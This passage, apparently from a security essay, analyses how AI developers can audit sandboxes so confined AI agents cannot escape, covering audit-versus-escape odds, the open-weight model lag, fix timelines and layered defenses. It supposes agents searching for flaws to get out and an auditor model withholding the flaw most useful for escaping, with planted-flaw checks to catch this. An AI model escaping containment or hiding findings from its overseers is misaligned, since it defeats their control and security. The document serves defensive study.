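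The most dangerous flaws are moderately hard to find. The audit will almost certainly find an easy flaw, and the agents will probably miss an extremely subtle one. Even for moderately hard flaws, the chance that the audit misses one and the agents find it has an upper limit that depends only on how A compares with B.

| Audit attempts compared with later escape attempts | Highest possible chance for one flaw |
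|---|---|
| One tenth as many | 72% |
| Equally many | 25% |
| 10 times as many | 3.5% |
| 100 times as many | 0.4% |

A developer can therefore protect itself against flaws, however hard they are to find, by searching much harder than its agents will. This is practical because most agents never try to escape. But the limit on risk applies to each flaw separately. If there were ten flaws, each of the difficulty that poses the greatest risk, an audit ten times as large as the agents' later search would still leave a 30% chance of an escape.

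Finally, the developer can immediately fix what it finds, at least in code it controls. In November, Richard Horne, the head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, made a similar point about software in general. He said that AI lets people find and fix vulnerabilities faster than ever, as Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. His example was the Linux kernel, which had more than a thousand vulnerabilities fixed in one month.

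### Problems with auditing by the model to be contained

The new model has to run somewhere while it searches the sandbox for flaws, and the developer can't safely rely on that same sandbox for the audit until it knows the sandbox can hold this model. According to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. Those evaluations involved much the same work as an audit would.

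The developer can avoid most of this problem by making the audit environment simpler than the sandbox being audited. A model that searches a copy of the code doesn't need the internet, a package server or any connection to customers, so the developer can put the copy on physically separate machines with nothing valuable on them. AISI likewise kept internet access off throughout its test. The model's reports and proposed fixes still have to leave the machines, so someone other than that model should review each fix before it is installed.

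Even a very good audit may miss a flaw. If a boundary has 20 flaws and an audit has a 99% chance of finding each one, there is an 18% chance that it misses at least one. One missed flaw is enough for an agent to get through if there is no other barrier.

Defenders may also be unable to act on the results as quickly as the argument in their favor requires. David Chismon of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted by Martin, warns that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker loses little if an AI agent breaks something, but a developer that lets an agent automatically change its weight storage could interrupt its own service or create a new vulnerability.

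Using the same model as auditor and confined agent helps the defender if, as Chauvin expects, the two searches for bugs overlap heavily. This protection ends when a different model replaces the confined one, and it is weaker if an agent's work takes it into parts of the boundary that the audit didn't cover. If the developer uses the same model to search the code, write the fixes and monitor the agents, one blind spot could affect all three tasks.

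The auditor might also withhold a flaw it finds. If training had led it to seek access outside the sandbox, it could report 40 flaws and leave out the one most useful for escaping. The developer could check for this by planting known flaws in a copy of the code. A model that withheld a random 10% of its finds would withhold at least one of 20 planted flaws 88% of the time, provided it found them all. A model that withheld only one particular flaw would probably pass this test. Searches by other developers' models are a better check, because they would reveal the missing flaw unless those models overlooked it or withheld it too.

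There is some evidence that newer models are less likely to behave this way. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within the limits of its task. But GPT-6 Astra is much better at breaking into networks when told to. A developer that trusts an audit because of the first result is relying on the model to behave well, and a sandbox should still work if the model misbehaves.

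### Outside thieves and the open-weight lag

An outside thief trying to copy model weights can usually use only publicly available models to help. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are the hardest of these for AI companies to restrict. A defender's lead over many thieves therefore lasts as long as open-weight models take to catch up with the best closed models.

Lbath and colleagues collected several 2026 estimates of this lag. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation placed GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading American models. AISI and the research group Epoch AI estimated four to seven months. Across twelve security benchmarks, open-weight models took about eight months to match closed ones, with a range of 5.4 to 10 months. If these estimates hold, an open-weight model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra would appear between March and July 2027.

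Documented uses on real software came later. Open-weight systems took almost 14 months to find real vulnerabilities as accurately as the first closed system that needed no human help. Lbath and colleagues treat this delay as an upper bound, because someone may have matched that accuracy earlier with open models and not published the results. A cautious defender should therefore plan with the shorter estimates.

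Whether four or eight months is long enough depends on who fixes the software. In the example below, the search takes ten days, as OpenAI's kernel search did. An outside supplier then takes 110 days to write a fix, which is typical for the Zero Day Initiative, and the developer takes another 30 days to install it. For its own code, the developer takes a week to write a fix and a day to install it. The 30 days, the week and the day are invented.

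| Who maintains the software | Days until the fix is in place | Days to spare with a four-month lag | Days to spare with an eight-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer itself | 18 | 102 | 222 |
| An outside supplier | 150 | none (30 days late) | 90 |

The developer gains time if it starts searching for bugs before it releases the model, since the lag is usually measured from release. But it has to start again with each new model. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra came out about four months apart, which is roughly how long a supplier needs to fix one round of findings.

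Some thieves don't have to wait for open-weight models. A hostile state might have strong models of its own. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, and said that cheap, capable open models or illegal resellers of closed ones had helped to lower attackers' costs (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). But none of the attacks used a new weakness, so most of these attackers do not yet seem to use AI to find unknown flaws.

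The open-weight lag doesn't protect against a model inside the developer's own sandbox. That model may be newer than any the public can use, and newer than the model that last audited the sandbox. The developer's lead is then only the time between auditing the sandbox with the new model and putting that model to work, so a developer that skips the audit to save time has no lead.

### Designing for a flaw that remains

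A small boundary has fewer flaws, and if every new model can make an old audit out of date, it also saves work because the developer can search all of a small program again each time. The developer may also be able to prove parts of it correct, and a valid proof stays valid as models improve. After the Zero Energy result, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organizations to expose less to the internet and install patches within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The same advice applies to whatever an agent can reach from inside a sandbox.

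Using several layers also helps, but a better model may get through all of them more easily. Suppose a sandbox has three independent layers, and an older model has a 10% chance of getting through each. Its chance of getting through all three is 0.1%. If a newer model has a 50% chance at each layer, its overall chance is 12.5%, or 125 times as high. The developer can limit this increase by including at least one layer that doesn't depend on the model failing to find a software flaw, such as having no physical connection. If the newer model still has only a 10% chance of getting through that layer, its overall chance falls to 2.5%. OpenAI's redesigned research systems also use several layers, though most of them are software.

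There is evidence that separation limits the damage from flaws. Lbath and colleagues cite a study of Site Isolation, a Chrome feature that keeps websites in separate processes. Between 2014 and 2018, people had reported 94 flaws of the kind it guards against, and such reports fell from 9 to 2 in six months. But none of the studies they graded, including this one, tested a defense against an AI attacker.

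A developer should also plan for a model finding a flaw that the audit missed. It can keep weights and powerful credentials off any machine that an agent could reach by exploiting a single flaw, and give staff the authority to stop a test before they understand an alarm. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, which would have left an alert security team time to intervene, but its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes. A response plan that was fast enough for one model may be too slow for the next, so the developer should rehearse it with each new model.

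AISI's next version of the range will have separate tests for models that start outside the network and models that start with a foothold inside it. The second starting point is closer to that of an agent in a sandbox. A version with active defenders could measure how often they stop a model that has already found a way through, which is the most useful measurement still missing.
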